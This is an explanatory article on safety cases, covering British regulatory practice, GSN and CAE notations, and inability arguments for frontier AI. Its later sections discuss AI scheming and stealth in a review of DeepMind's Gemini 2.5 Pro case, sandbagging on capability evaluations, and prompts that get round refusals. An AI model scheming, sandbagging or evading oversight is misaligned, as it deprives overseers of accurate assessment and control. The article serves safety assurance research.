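# Safety case templates for AI systems: inability arguments, Goal Structuring Notation and British practice

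## What a safety case is and why Britain relies on them

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In Britain nobody may run a nuclear power station or an offshore oil platform without one, and similar rules now apply to the railways, the armed forces and the makers of hospital software. Since 2024 AI companies and government researchers have been trying to write the same kind of argument for the most capable AI models. Much of that work consists of templates, argument structures that a company can fill in for its own model. One template is for an inability argument, in which the company claims that its model is too weak to cause a given harm even with no safeguards in place.

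The usual British definition comes from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in one stated use and one stated environment. *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* (Inge, Gardner and Brooking, 2024) quotes a 2023 edition that replaces "system" with "product, service or system". Because a safety case is limited to the stated use and environment, a case for a crane on a dock does not cover the same crane on the deck of a ship, and an owner who moves it has to make a new case.

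The argument also changes as the system does. Inge and colleagues describe a naval case that begins, before the ship exists, as an argument that a safe design is feasible. It later becomes an argument about how the builders made the ship, then about how crews maintain and operate it. The ministry's guidance for its project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), therefore distinguishes the safety case, the whole growing body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises it. In everyday speech, people call both "the safety case".

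### How it differs from other safety documents

Several kinds of document resemble safety cases and are often included in them. The most similar is a risk assessment, which sets out what could go wrong, how likely each mishap is and how bad it would be. ASEMS puts it at the core of the safety case. But a table of rated risks leaves readers to work out whether the total risk is acceptable and whether to trust the ratings. A test report only records what a system did under certain conditions. Somebody still has to argue that those conditions resemble real use and that the tests would have caught the failures people worry about.

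An operator submits a safety case to obtain a certificate, which records an authority's decision. A certificate for a single component can also serve as evidence in the safety case for the ship that contains it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that neither a list of good practices nor a collection of relevant information amounts to a safety case. A developer could follow every recommended step and still release something dangerous. The developer must defend a claim about the outcome, that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, and explain why the evidence is enough.

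Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York, gives practical reasons for spelling out the argument (Kelly, 2011). Reviewers find it hard to judge whether a submission is complete when the evidence is scattered and the reasoning implicit. Developers also know more about their products than regulators do.

### The regulator sets the goal

British safety law relies on safety cases because of how it divides work between regulator and company. A prescriptive rule specifies the precaution. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) gives the example of the Power Press Regulations of 1965: once a press's tools had been set, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. A goal-setting rule specifies only the result, as the Factories Act 1961 did: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The factory owner had to decide which parts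 were dangerous and what sort of fence to use.

Prescription has a respectable record. Wilkinson notes that many people credited the power press rules, at least in combination with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents. Prescription works less well where the technology is new or every installation is different, because whoever writes the rule must already know the hazards. Sujan, Habli and colleagues, who reviewed practice in six British industries, also report complaints in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016) that prescription encourages compliance without much understanding of the risks and can hold back innovation. Under a goal-setting regime, the company chooses its own methods but must use a safety case to convince the regulator that it has met the goal.

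The regulator can prohibit the activity if the case has serious shortcomings, so this is some way from letting companies police themselves. Wilkinson explains that once the regulator accepts a case, the operator must by law take the precautions it described there, and running the installation in any other way is an offence.

British law generally requires risk to be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rather than eliminated. The phrase got its meaning from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about the death of an employee. The court held that the risk must be weighed against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An owner may leave a precaution out only by showing that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives its staff some extreme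 examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly would not.

A company using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a measure that costs £2 million and prevents £1 million worth of harm. Under ALARP it may have to adopt the measure anyway, because it can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The bigger the risk, the larger the imbalance it may have to accept. HSE has no formula for this. Inspectors usually compare what a company does with recognised good practice. Where none exists (HSE's example is a new technology), they go back to first principles.

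Some critics object that the whole idea makes certain preventable accidents acceptable. Sujan and colleagues recall the anger when Britain's railways decided against fitting automatic train protection across the network, after British Rail calculated that the costs far outweighed the benefits. HSE concedes that harm will sometimes occur even where a company has reduced the risk as far as the law requires, and that only stopping the activity would remove the risk altogether.

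### From nuclear licensing to health software

The nuclear industry came first. After the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959 and revised it in 1965, and operators still hold their licences under the 1965 Act. Condition 23 of the licence obliges the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and conditions 14 and 15 govern how it prepares and reviews its cases. In its June 2026 guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, but tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation. A new passage in the guide says that a company that uses AI to draft or analyse a safety case should be open about where and how.

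The oil and gas industry adopted safety cases late, after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988 destroyed a major North Sea production platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the government accepted all 106 recommendations he published in November 1990. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each of their installations (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

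Chemical plants on land had been preparing written safety reports since 1984, under rules that followed the explosion at Flixborough in 1974 and the dioxin release at Seveso, in Italy, two years later. Cullen wanted more from offshore operators. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), written by the then head of HSE's offshore division, explains that the onshore reports only had to give certain information, while an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. The burden of proof was on the operator, and HSE then had to decide whether to accept the case.

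The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992, and after 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully run an installation without an accepted case. Operators found faults while preparing their cases. Wilkinson describes one that found long stretches of pressure relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications. Another decided to put its living quarters on a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge, and calculated the bridge's length from the predicted consequences of a pipe failure on the main complex.

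It is harder to prove that the regime as a whole saved lives. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported a substantial reduction in risk, against compliance costs of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. But the risk figures came from a limited number of the operators' own safety cases. The effect of the regulations is also hard to separate from the shock of the disaster. In a survey of managers at 21 companies, nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence.

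The railways got their own safety case regulations in 1994, when privatisation was splitting up the network and the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash were still recent. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of procurement in 1996. One of them was discredited in 2006 by the loss of a Nimrod aircraft with 14 people aboard, which Haddon-Cave (2017) investigated. The national body for health care information technology used the defence standard as its model when it began to require a "clinical safety case" for health software.

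Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted safety cases without relying on empirical evidence that they work. They did so because stating the reasoning openly seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. That is a reasonable but modest justification, because aircraft certification requires no safety case and civil aviation has extremely low accident rates.

### Objectives, arguments, evidence and scope

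Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They illustrate these components with a sketch of a safety case for an imaginary AI model that anyone with a free online account can use.

The objective is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, defined in the sketch as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, imply that the developer has met the objective. Here the developer claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. To support this, the developer lists the dangerous capabilities that such harm would require and argues that the model has none of them. The evidence includes test results, outside testers' findings, a record of how experts chose the list of capabilities, and a forecast of how much the model might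 improve after release through better prompting and tools.

Scope covers the design of the model, who can use it and through what channel, and how long the conclusion lasts. The sketch leaves room for one year of expected improvement from prompting and tools, as well as for some further training. Once the model passes those margins the developer must write a new case. (The nuclear regulator, by comparison, normally expects a full review at least every ten years.)

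Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. They may work inside or outside the company, and the case then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sound even for near-term systems. Its weakest point is probably the link between its evidence and its objective, since it is hard to see how test results and expert opinion could establish a probability as small as one in ten million.

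### Cases, templates and patterns

A full safety case covers one system and includes real evidence. A safety case template keeps the claims and the links between them but leaves blanks for the system's name, setting and results. Inge and colleagues reproduce a small template from military aviation. Its top claim is that the product, service or system is acceptably safe to operate within set procedures and limits. Four claims support it: the design is safe; the project has found the hazards and manages them; people can operate and maintain the equipment safely; and a management system keeps practice safe.

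An argument pattern is smaller, a piece of reasoning that recurs in many cases. An engineer could use the pattern "The system is safe because we have dealt with every hazard on this list" to support the second of those aviation claims, or elsewhere. Writers use the two terms loosely, however, and Sujan and colleagues mention patterns and templates together, as ways of reusing common styles of reasoning.

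Templates save effort, but they also make it easy to produce a case without thinking. Inge and colleagues warn that writers of safety cases tend to assume the top claim is true without testing the argument beneath it. A writer who cites "documentation" as the control for a hazard has to name the documents and make sure they contain the relevant details for that system.

### Why AI developers took up the idea

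The systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Their developers judge danger largely through capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a particular thing, such as break into a computer network. By late 2024 sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take when a model reaches them. Buhl and colleagues point out that following such a policy does not show that the policy is adequate. In a safety case, the developer would have to defend the policy's capability thresholds and explain why a model below them is safe enough to release.

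The British government took an interest in safety cases for AI through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In 2024 AISI set out plans for research on safety cases and noted that two developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already included something similar in their policies for more capable models. AISI reasoned, much as in the older argument for goal-setting rules, that safety cases suit a fast-moving field in which developers take different approaches, because each can argue for its own system in its own way. AISI also judged that the models of 2024 lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability evaluations were therefore enough for those risks. It thought full safety cases were not yet possible for much stronger models, and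 proposed "sketches" instead, which are partial cases that go into detail and guess where they have to. Critics can find flaws in a sketch more easily than in a general template, but a sketch applies to fewer systems.

Some safety engineers doubt that AI researchers have borrowed the right part of the practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI with aerospace, where a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one item in the argument. They say AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished and rest on the developer's failure to find a problem. They want the case to cover earlier choices too, such as changes to training that might prevent a dangerous capability from appearing. This criticism applies especially to inability arguments, because they depend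 heavily on tests of the finished model.

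## How Goal Structuring Notation works, and how it differs from Claims Arguments Evidence

Until the 1990s engineers wrote safety arguments almost entirely in prose. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) sets the argument out as a diagram, with separate symbols for claims, evidence and the links between them. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) is a simpler British notation for the same purpose. The best-known British inability template, which deals with cyber attacks, is in CAE, while researchers at the University of York use GSN for their machine learning patterns. Comparing the template with the patterns therefore requires translating one notation into the other.

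### Origins at York

Tim Kelly is the person most often linked with GSN, but work on it began before he arrived at York. According to *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, which the University of York wrote to show the impact of its research, a group there first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 model of argument. In Toulmin's model, a claim rests on data, and a general rule, the warrant, connects the two. For example, the claim that a driver is breaking the speed limit might rest on the data that the car is travelling at 80 miles an hour, with the warrant that no British road has a limit above 70. Toulmin also allowed for exceptions. If the car is on a private road, the claim fails even though the speed is correct.

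Industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, from the whole system down to a single test, which Toulmin's model did not support. The York group therefore combined his ideas with the goal hierarchies that software engineers were starting to use for system requirements. Rolls-Royce and other companies tried the resulting notation in pilot projects but used it inconsistently. Kelly, who had joined York as a research student in 1994, published clearer definitions and a step-by-step method in 1998.

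A group of companies and academics issued the first GSN community standard in November 2011. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional association, now maintains it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) is still the latest edition, according to *Goal structuring notation*, a web page by Adelard, the London consultancy that developed CAE. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls GSN the most commonly used notation for safety arguments. Adelard sells software for both GSN and CAE, and the University of York cites a report from the company that 75% of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

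### Six elements and two kinds of arrow

GSN has six basic elements.

| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The system can tolerate the failure of any single component. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller goals support a larger one | Argument over all hazards |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Fault tree for hazard H1 |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition, or a reference to background information | List of system hazards |
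| Assumption | Oval with an A | A statement the author relies on without supporting it | The list contains all credible hazards. |
| Justification | Oval with a J | A reason for a goal or strategy | The industry standard permits this approach. |

Despite its name, a solution in Goal Structuring Notation is only a reference to a piece of evidence, preferably to the relevant section of a report.

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. A "supported by" arrow has a solid head and runs from a claim down to whatever supports it. It can lead from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. It cannot lead directly from a strategy to a solution, so the author must state a claim before citing evidence for it. An "in context of" arrow has a hollow head and leads from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. No chain of arrows may return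 to its starting point, because a goal would then support itself. But one goal or test report can support several goals.

Under SCSC's rules, a goal is a full sentence containing a single claim, a solution is a noun phrase, and a strategy usually starts with words such as "Argument by". Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath their goal or strategy, and nothing lower down may contradict them. A justification applies only to the element beside it. Authors mark an unfinished branch with a hollow diamond at the bottom.

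An author who draws arrows from a goal to its supporting goals makes the strong assertion that the supporting goals are together sufficient to establish it. In its guidance for reviewers, SCSC accepts that safety arguments are generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable rather than certain. It also warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

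### Kelly's six steps

Kelly's method works from the top of the diagram downwards. SCSC illustrates it with a fictional factory press:

1. Identify the goal. The press is acceptably safe to operate at a particular plant.
2. Define the basis of the goal. The author adds contexts that refer to the design of the press, its operation and the plant. "Acceptably safe" needs no definition yet, because the rest of the argument will give it a meaning.
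3. Identify a strategy. The author chooses two: to address every known operating hazard, and to show that the press complies with the relevant standards and regulations.
4. Define the basis of the strategy. The author cites the list of hazards and the list of standards, and adds any assumptions or justifications that a doubtful reader would want to see.
5. Elaborate the strategy. Each hazard gets its own goal, for instance that the design sufficiently reduces the risk of an operator's hands getting caught in the drive machinery. The author then returns to step 1 with each new goal.
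6. Identify the solution. Once a goal is specific enough to check directly, the author cites the evidence. In the example, an inspection report supports a claim about the press's protective features.

Authors often discover at the last step that the evidence is missing or covers less than the goal does. If they cannot find more, they have to weaken the goal to fit the evidence, and then revise every goal higher in the diagram that depended on it.

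SCSC also describes a way of building the argument upwards from the evidence, for projects that have plenty of test reports but no argument. AI developers who start a safety case after training the model are in a similar position. The author writes down what each piece of evidence shows as a goal, then looks for larger goals that several of these could support. After adding each new goal, the author checks the argument beneath it for gaps. SCSC recommends this method only to people with experience of GSN, and warns them not to use evidence to support goals it does not directly address.

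### Patterns, modules and challenges

The York group added symbols for argument patterns in 1997. A pattern contains placeholders, as in "{System} is acceptably safe in {setting}", and a small triangle marks each element that must be filled in. A solid ball on an arrow means the author repeats the branch, perhaps once for every hazard, and a hollow ball means the branch is optional. A solid diamond marks a choice between branches, and the label "1 of 3" means the author picks one of three.

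An author can easily reuse a pattern in a case that it does not fit. *Safety Case Patterns*, a paper on the York work, therefore recommends recording the intent, context and applicability of each reusable argument. The paper also rules out whole reusable safety cases as an aim. SCSC adds that a pattern's description should make clear how much work remains after the author has applied the pattern.

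SCSC uses the word "template" more narrowly than AI researchers do. A GSN template comes with a table of data to fill its blanks, and must not contain unfinished branches. In SCSC's example, the author draws an argument about aircraft software once, and the table lists three hazards for the braking software, such as overrunning the runway, and two for the fuel control software. AI safety case templates often have unfinished branches, which would make them patterns in GSN's terms.

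Modules divide a large argument into parts that different people can write. York developed them after the defence companies QinetiQ and BAE Systems asked in 2000 for a way to assemble safety cases for aircraft electronics. An author who relies on a goal from another module repeats it word for word as an "away goal", and thereby asserts that the two modules' contexts are consistent. A hospital could cite a supplier's claim about its software's accuracy this way, but only if the claim covers the conditions in which the hospital will use the software. If nobody knows yet which module will provide the support, the author can leave the connection to a separate "contract" module.

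Version 3 of the standard introduced two ways of expressing doubt. A solid square on an arrow refers the reader to a separate argument about why that step deserves confidence. A dashed arrow represents a challenge, GSN's version of a defeater, and runs from a counter-claim or counter-evidence to any element or arrow in the original argument. If the challenge succeeds, the author puts a cross over its target. The author may also direct a challenge at another challenge.

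SCSC stresses that critics must choose the right target. They often attack sound evidence when the problem is that the author has concluded too much from it. In that case, the dashed arrow should point to the "supported by" arrow, not the solution.

### A worked example: sorting hospital scans

In this fictional example, a hospital wants to use an AI tool that sorts emergency head scans so that radiologists can read the most urgent ones first. All the figures are also fictional. In the list below, G stands for goal, S for strategy, Sn for solution, C for context, A for assumption and J for justification. Each indented element belongs to the nearest element above it that is indented one level less.

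- G1: The tool is acceptably safe for sorting emergency head scans at this hospital.
  - C1: Specification of the tool, version 2.1
  - C2: The tool changes the order of the queue and does nothing else.
  - S1: Argument over each identified hazard
    - C3: Hazard log
    - A1: The hazard log contains every credible hazard.
    - J1: The hospital's safety policy recommends arguing hazard by hazard.
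    - G2: The risk from urgent scans that the tool places too low in the queue is acceptable.
      - C4: An urgent scan is one that shows bleeding in or around the brain.
      - S2: Argument over the frequency of errors and the delay they cause
        - G3: The tool puts at least 95% of urgent scans in the top band.
          - G4: Version 2.1 put 388 of 400 urgent scans in the top band during testing.
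            - Sn1: Test report, table of results
        - G5: A radiologist reads every scan within two hours of its arrival.
          - Sn2: Queue records from the hospital's trial
    - G6: The risk from a breakdown of the tool is acceptable.
      - G7: The queue returns to order of arrival within one minute of a breakdown.
        - Sn3: Breakdown test report, section 3

Every line of support ends in a solution, so the argument is complete in form. The test result in G4 is 97%, but the claim in G3 is only 95%, to leave some margin for chance. Whether two hours is an acceptable wait for a patient with bleeding on the brain is a medical judgement that the diagram can't settle, but G5 includes the figure, so a doctor can object to it.

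### A mistake, and how a reviewer finds it

If the author deletes G5 and Sn2 and rewrites S2 as "Radiologists read every scan promptly, so a low place in the queue does little harm", the argument still reads as smoothly. But S2 now contains a claim about the hospital, and in GSN an author cannot attach evidence to a strategy. SCSC lists this among the common mistakes.

SCSC's review procedure, which draws on a 2007 paper by Kelly, has four main steps:

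1. Understand the argument, and check that each element is doing its proper job.
2. Look for faults in the structure, such as circular reasoning or goals without support.
3. Ask whether the author has explained enough for a reader to follow the reasoning.
4. Try to defeat the argument.

The reviewer also audits the evidence, to make sure that it exists and supports what the author claims.

The fault in S2 shows up in step 1, because a strategy should describe a way of arguing, but S2 asserts something about radiologists. The reviewer can confirm this by deleting S2, since a GSN argument should still hold without any of its strategies. With S2 gone, G2 depends entirely on G3, and nothing in the argument covers what happens to the urgent scans, up to 5% of them, that the tool may put in the wrong place.

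The author then has to restore G5 and go back to the queue records. If they show that some scans waited five hours at the weekend, G5 is false as written. The author can change it to "within five hours", but must then decide whether G2 and G1 are still believable.

The author could make other common mistakes in the same example. They could attach the test report to G3 as a context, although it is evidence and belongs in a solution. Or they could put Sn1 directly under G1, which would leave readers to work out how a table of results shows that the tool is safe. SCSC also warns against writing a whole essay in one box and against using undefined words such as "timely" and "appropriate".

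In step 4, the reviewer looks for weaknesses that correct notation cannot prevent. One is poor coverage, where the evidence covers only some of the hazards. Another is dependency, where two pieces of evidence seem to confirm each other but both come from the same flawed model of the system.

Here the reviewer might notice that radiologists could treat a low place in the queue as an all-clear and read those scans less carefully, a hazard that neither G2 nor G6 deals with. The reviewer would add a new goal, "Radiologists may read low-ranked scans less carefully", and draw a dashed arrow from it to A1. Evidence for the new goal, perhaps an audit of the radiologists' reports, would complete the challenge. The author would then have to add the hazard to the log and argue that the hospital can manage it.

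SCSC calls a direct dispute over the facts a rebuttal. It uses "undercutting" for cases where the facts are right but the conclusion does not follow from them, and its example is the car on the private road. G4 and G3 are open to the same kind of objection. The tool could have sorted 388 of the 400 test scans correctly and still do much worse at this hospital if the test scans came from different machines.

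### Claims Arguments Evidence and its building blocks

Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines CAE's three basic elements. A claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false. An argument, in CAE's sense, is a node that describes how the author supports a claim. Evidence is a reference to the material that backs it up. Definitions and scope go into the claim itself. Authors can leave out the argument node when the reasoning is straightforward or their readers already understand it.

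With so few rules, authors developed many different styles, and it was hard to compare their cases. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, proposed a set of standard argument steps, or blocks, based on an analysis of real cases. The five blocks appear with their definitions in a later paper about software for drawing them, Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* (2015):

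- Decomposition divides some aspect of a claim into parts. S1 in the hospital example does this, hazard by hazard.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. A supplier might test version 2.0 of the tool and argue that version 2.1 is equivalent.
- Concretion gives a claim a more precise meaning. "The tool is accurate" might become "The tool puts at least 95% of urgent scans in the top band".
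- Calculation, or proof, derives a value from other values. The hospital could estimate how many urgent scans will wait more than an hour from the tool's error rate and the length of the queue.
- Evidence incorporation links a claim to evidence that directly supports it, as Sn1 supports G4.

Each block also has a side-warrant, which explains whether the smaller claims really imply the larger one, and under what conditions. The idea comes from Toulmin's warrant. For decomposition, let P(X) be the claim that X has some property P, and let X₁ to Xₙ be the parts of X. The side-warrant then reads:

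(X = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) ∧ P(X₁) ∧ P(X₂) ∧ … ∧ P(Xₙ) ⇒ P(X)

The side-warrant is that if X consists of these parts and every part has the property, then X has it too. This is often false for safety. For example, two medicines that are each safe can be dangerous in combination. Writing the side-warrant down at least gives an author a chance to notice when it doesn't hold.

Netkachova and colleagues also apply stricter rules than the basic notation. Every claim above the evidence must have exactly one supporting argument node, and every argument node must be supported by at least one smaller claim or piece of evidence. GSN allows a goal to have several strategies or none.

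### Translating between the notations

The Object Management Group (OMG), a computing standards body, has drafted a mapping from both notations to a shared data model. The table follows OMG's *Annex A* where it gives a counterpart. Otherwise, it follows the definitions of the two notations.

| GSN | CAE | What changes in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | Very little |
| Strategy | Argument | A strategy is always optional. An argument node is optional in basic CAE but compulsory with the blocks. |
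| Solution | Evidence | Very little |
| Context | Part of the claim's text, or a hexagonal "other" node | Context may lose its separate symbol. |
| Assumption | A claim without support, or part of a side-warrant | CAE has no special symbol for it among its three basic elements. |
| Justification | Text in the argument node, or part of a side-warrant | The reason becomes part of the argument step. |
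| "Supported by" arrow | "Is a subclaim of", "supports" or "is evidence for" | The arrow changes direction, since CAE arrows point up towards the claim. |
| "In context of" arrow | No direct equivalent | The author has to move the information into text or an "other" node. |
| Challenge | Defeater | Basic CAE has no symbol for it. |

Defeaters are part of Assurance 2.0, a more rigorous development of CAE. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) contrasts the use of defeaters with traditional safety cases, which present only the positive argument for their top claim.

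GSN makes assumptions easier to see than CAE does. A1 has its own symbol, so a reviewer can find it quickly and challenge it. In basic CAE, the author could write "The tool is safe against all credible hazards, as listed in the hazard log", and a reader might easily miss the assumption that the log is complete.

However, GSN lets authors say very little about why one claim follows from another. They can leave out strategies and justifications, and any strategy they include only has to describe the approach. In the hospital example, nothing explains the step from G4 to G3, even though that step goes from 400 old scans to every urgent scan the hospital will take in future.

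With CAE blocks, the author would have to treat that step as a substitution and write a side-warrant stating that the test scans are equivalent to the hospital's own scans for this purpose. In GSN, the author can express the same thing by adding a goal beside G4, "The test scans are representative of scans at this hospital". That goal needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of the scanners and the patients. Inability arguments contain a similar step whenever a developer tests a model on artificial tasks and infers what it could do in the real world.

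## What an inability argument claims

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), the British cyber template, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues define the claim of an inability argument as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". Safeguards include filters on the model's outputs, staff who watch for abuse and the model's tendency to refuse certain requests. To judge the claim, a reader has to imagine the system without any of them. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest picturing a model that its developer has published for anyone to run and alter.

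The developer only has to rule out realistic uses, not every conceivable one. Goemans and colleagues take a realistic setting to include the prompts, tools, further training, computing budget and internet access that people could practically give the model.

A model that refuses to write malicious software may still be able to write it, and a user may find a prompt that gets round the refusal. The "intrinsic argument" in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers both systems that could not cause serious harm however anyone modified them and systems trained to refuse forbidden instructions. Only the first kind is incapable in the strict sense.

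### Four reasons to think a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types. Suppose the harm is that terrorists use an AI model to develop a biological weapon. A developer could argue in any of these ways:

- Inability: the model could not give the terrorists meaningful help, even if they ran it on their own computers with no restrictions.
- Control: the model could help them, but measures around it, such as monitoring of its outputs, prevent this.
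- Trustworthiness: the model could help them but reliably won't, even when they disguise what they want.
- Deference: an AI adviser, at least as reliable as human decision-makers, judges that the model will not help them.

Clymer and colleagues compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant, is in jail or does not steal, or if the head of a security service vouches for its safety.

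Inability is the easiest safety argument to make, because a developer with a sound one does not have to predict how the model will behave or show that safeguards would stop it. Clymer and colleagues rated the tests behind such arguments highly for practicality and for the confidence they could provide, but poorly for use with very powerful models. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work, for example, would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. They expected developers to rely on inability first and turn to other kinds of argument as models improved.

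### The argument in numbered premises

Developers already make this argument implicitly whenever they cite capability evaluations to show that a system is safe, as AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out. For a single harm, it goes like this:

1. Causing the harm by a given route requires the model to have a certain capability.
2. If the model had that capability, it would score above a set threshold on certain proxy tasks.
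3. The model scored below the threshold, although evaluators had fully elicited its abilities.
4. So the model lacks the capability and cannot cause the harm by this route.
5. The routes that the developer has examined in this way cover all those that matter.
6. So the model cannot cause the harm.

Lines 4 and 6 are conclusions, and the others are premises. For route i, let Hᵢ mean that the model causes the harm by that route, Cᵢ that it has the necessary capability, sᵢ its score and tᵢ the threshold. H means that it causes the harm by any route that matters. Then:

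Hᵢ ⇒ Cᵢ

Cᵢ ⇒ sᵢ ≥ tᵢ

sᵢ < tᵢ

Therefore ¬Cᵢ, and therefore ¬Hᵢ

H ⇒ H₁ ∨ H₂ ∨ … ∨ Hₙ

Therefore ¬H

Each step uses the same rule: if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false. Suppose the route is a novice using the model to find a flaw in a water company's software. The developer claims that any model good enough to do this would solve at least 30% of a set of test puzzles. The model solves 5%, so it isn't good enough.

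The logic is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) show in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* how to get the same guarantee in Claims Arguments Evidence. Once side-warrants supply the missing "if … then" statements, each deductive step needs only two elementary rules of logic.

Validity depends on words keeping the same meaning throughout an argument. Barrett and colleagues warn that "uplift" may have a stricter sense near the top of an argument than further down. For example, a developer might show that a model gives novices no large advantage, then conclude that it gives them none. They also warn against circularity, as when evaluators design a test assuming that models lack the ability it is meant to measure. If an author avoids these mistakes, anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

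### Objections to the premises

Critics can attack the claim that a harm requires a capability by finding a case where the harm happened without the capability. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that severe harm would require the model to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

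The reviewers cited two accidents in reply. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both accidents, somebody had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed, with no stealth involved.

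Google DeepMind could answer that these were mistakes, while its argument concerned deliberate deception. Knight Capital's loss was also below the $1 billion that the reviewers counted as severe. The CrowdStrike case is harder to dismiss, because a saboteur could make a similar change and pass it off as a mistake. A developer can usually make this premise true by describing the route more narrowly, so that it requires the capability. The routes left out then need separate arguments.

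The link between the capability and the proxy tasks faces a different objection, which is that a model might fail the tests and still succeed at the real task. The tests might demand something extra, or the model might approach the real problem in another way. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks their model does badly on. The proxy tasks must therefore be ones that any dangerous model would pass, not just ones that resemble the harm. This means that failing a very hard test proves little about a model.

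Developers can respond by using easier tasks and lower thresholds. For example, a model that cannot find a flaw already described to it is unlikely to find unknown flaws by itself. Clymer and colleagues use the term "margin of safety" for the gap between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. The inference is weaker without a wide margin. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use.

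The reviewers also objected to treating capability as something a model either has or lacks. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts may score below the threshold and still be useful to an attacker who can try fifty times.

The premise about the score claims both that the model scored below the threshold, which anyone can check, and that it could not have done better, which is much harder to show. Evaluators may have used poor prompts, or the model may have been sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues address this mainly by training the model on examples of people doing the task correctly. If it still fails, that is strong evidence of inability, though they admit that nobody fully understands when this method works.

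No team can think of all the routes. Clymer and colleagues concede this and ask only that the developer's testers be "sufficiently competitive" with the people who might misuse the model. The British template takes a more ambitious approach, concentrating on the easiest routes.

### Is it enough to test the easiest routes?

Goemans and colleagues tell developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. In the symbols above, if C₁ is the capability for the easiest route, this reasoning requires that Cⱼ ⇒ C₁ for every harder route j. Then ¬C₁ rules out all the other capabilities, so the developer no longer needs a complete list of routes.

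This works when one underlying ability determines performance on every task. For example, someone who can't lift 20 kilograms can't lift 50. But a model's abilities may be as separate as swimming and cycling are in people, so failing one task may not mean it would fail another. "Easiest" also usually means easiest for people. A model could read thousands of lines of code with no trouble and then fail to complete an ordinary website's sign-up form.

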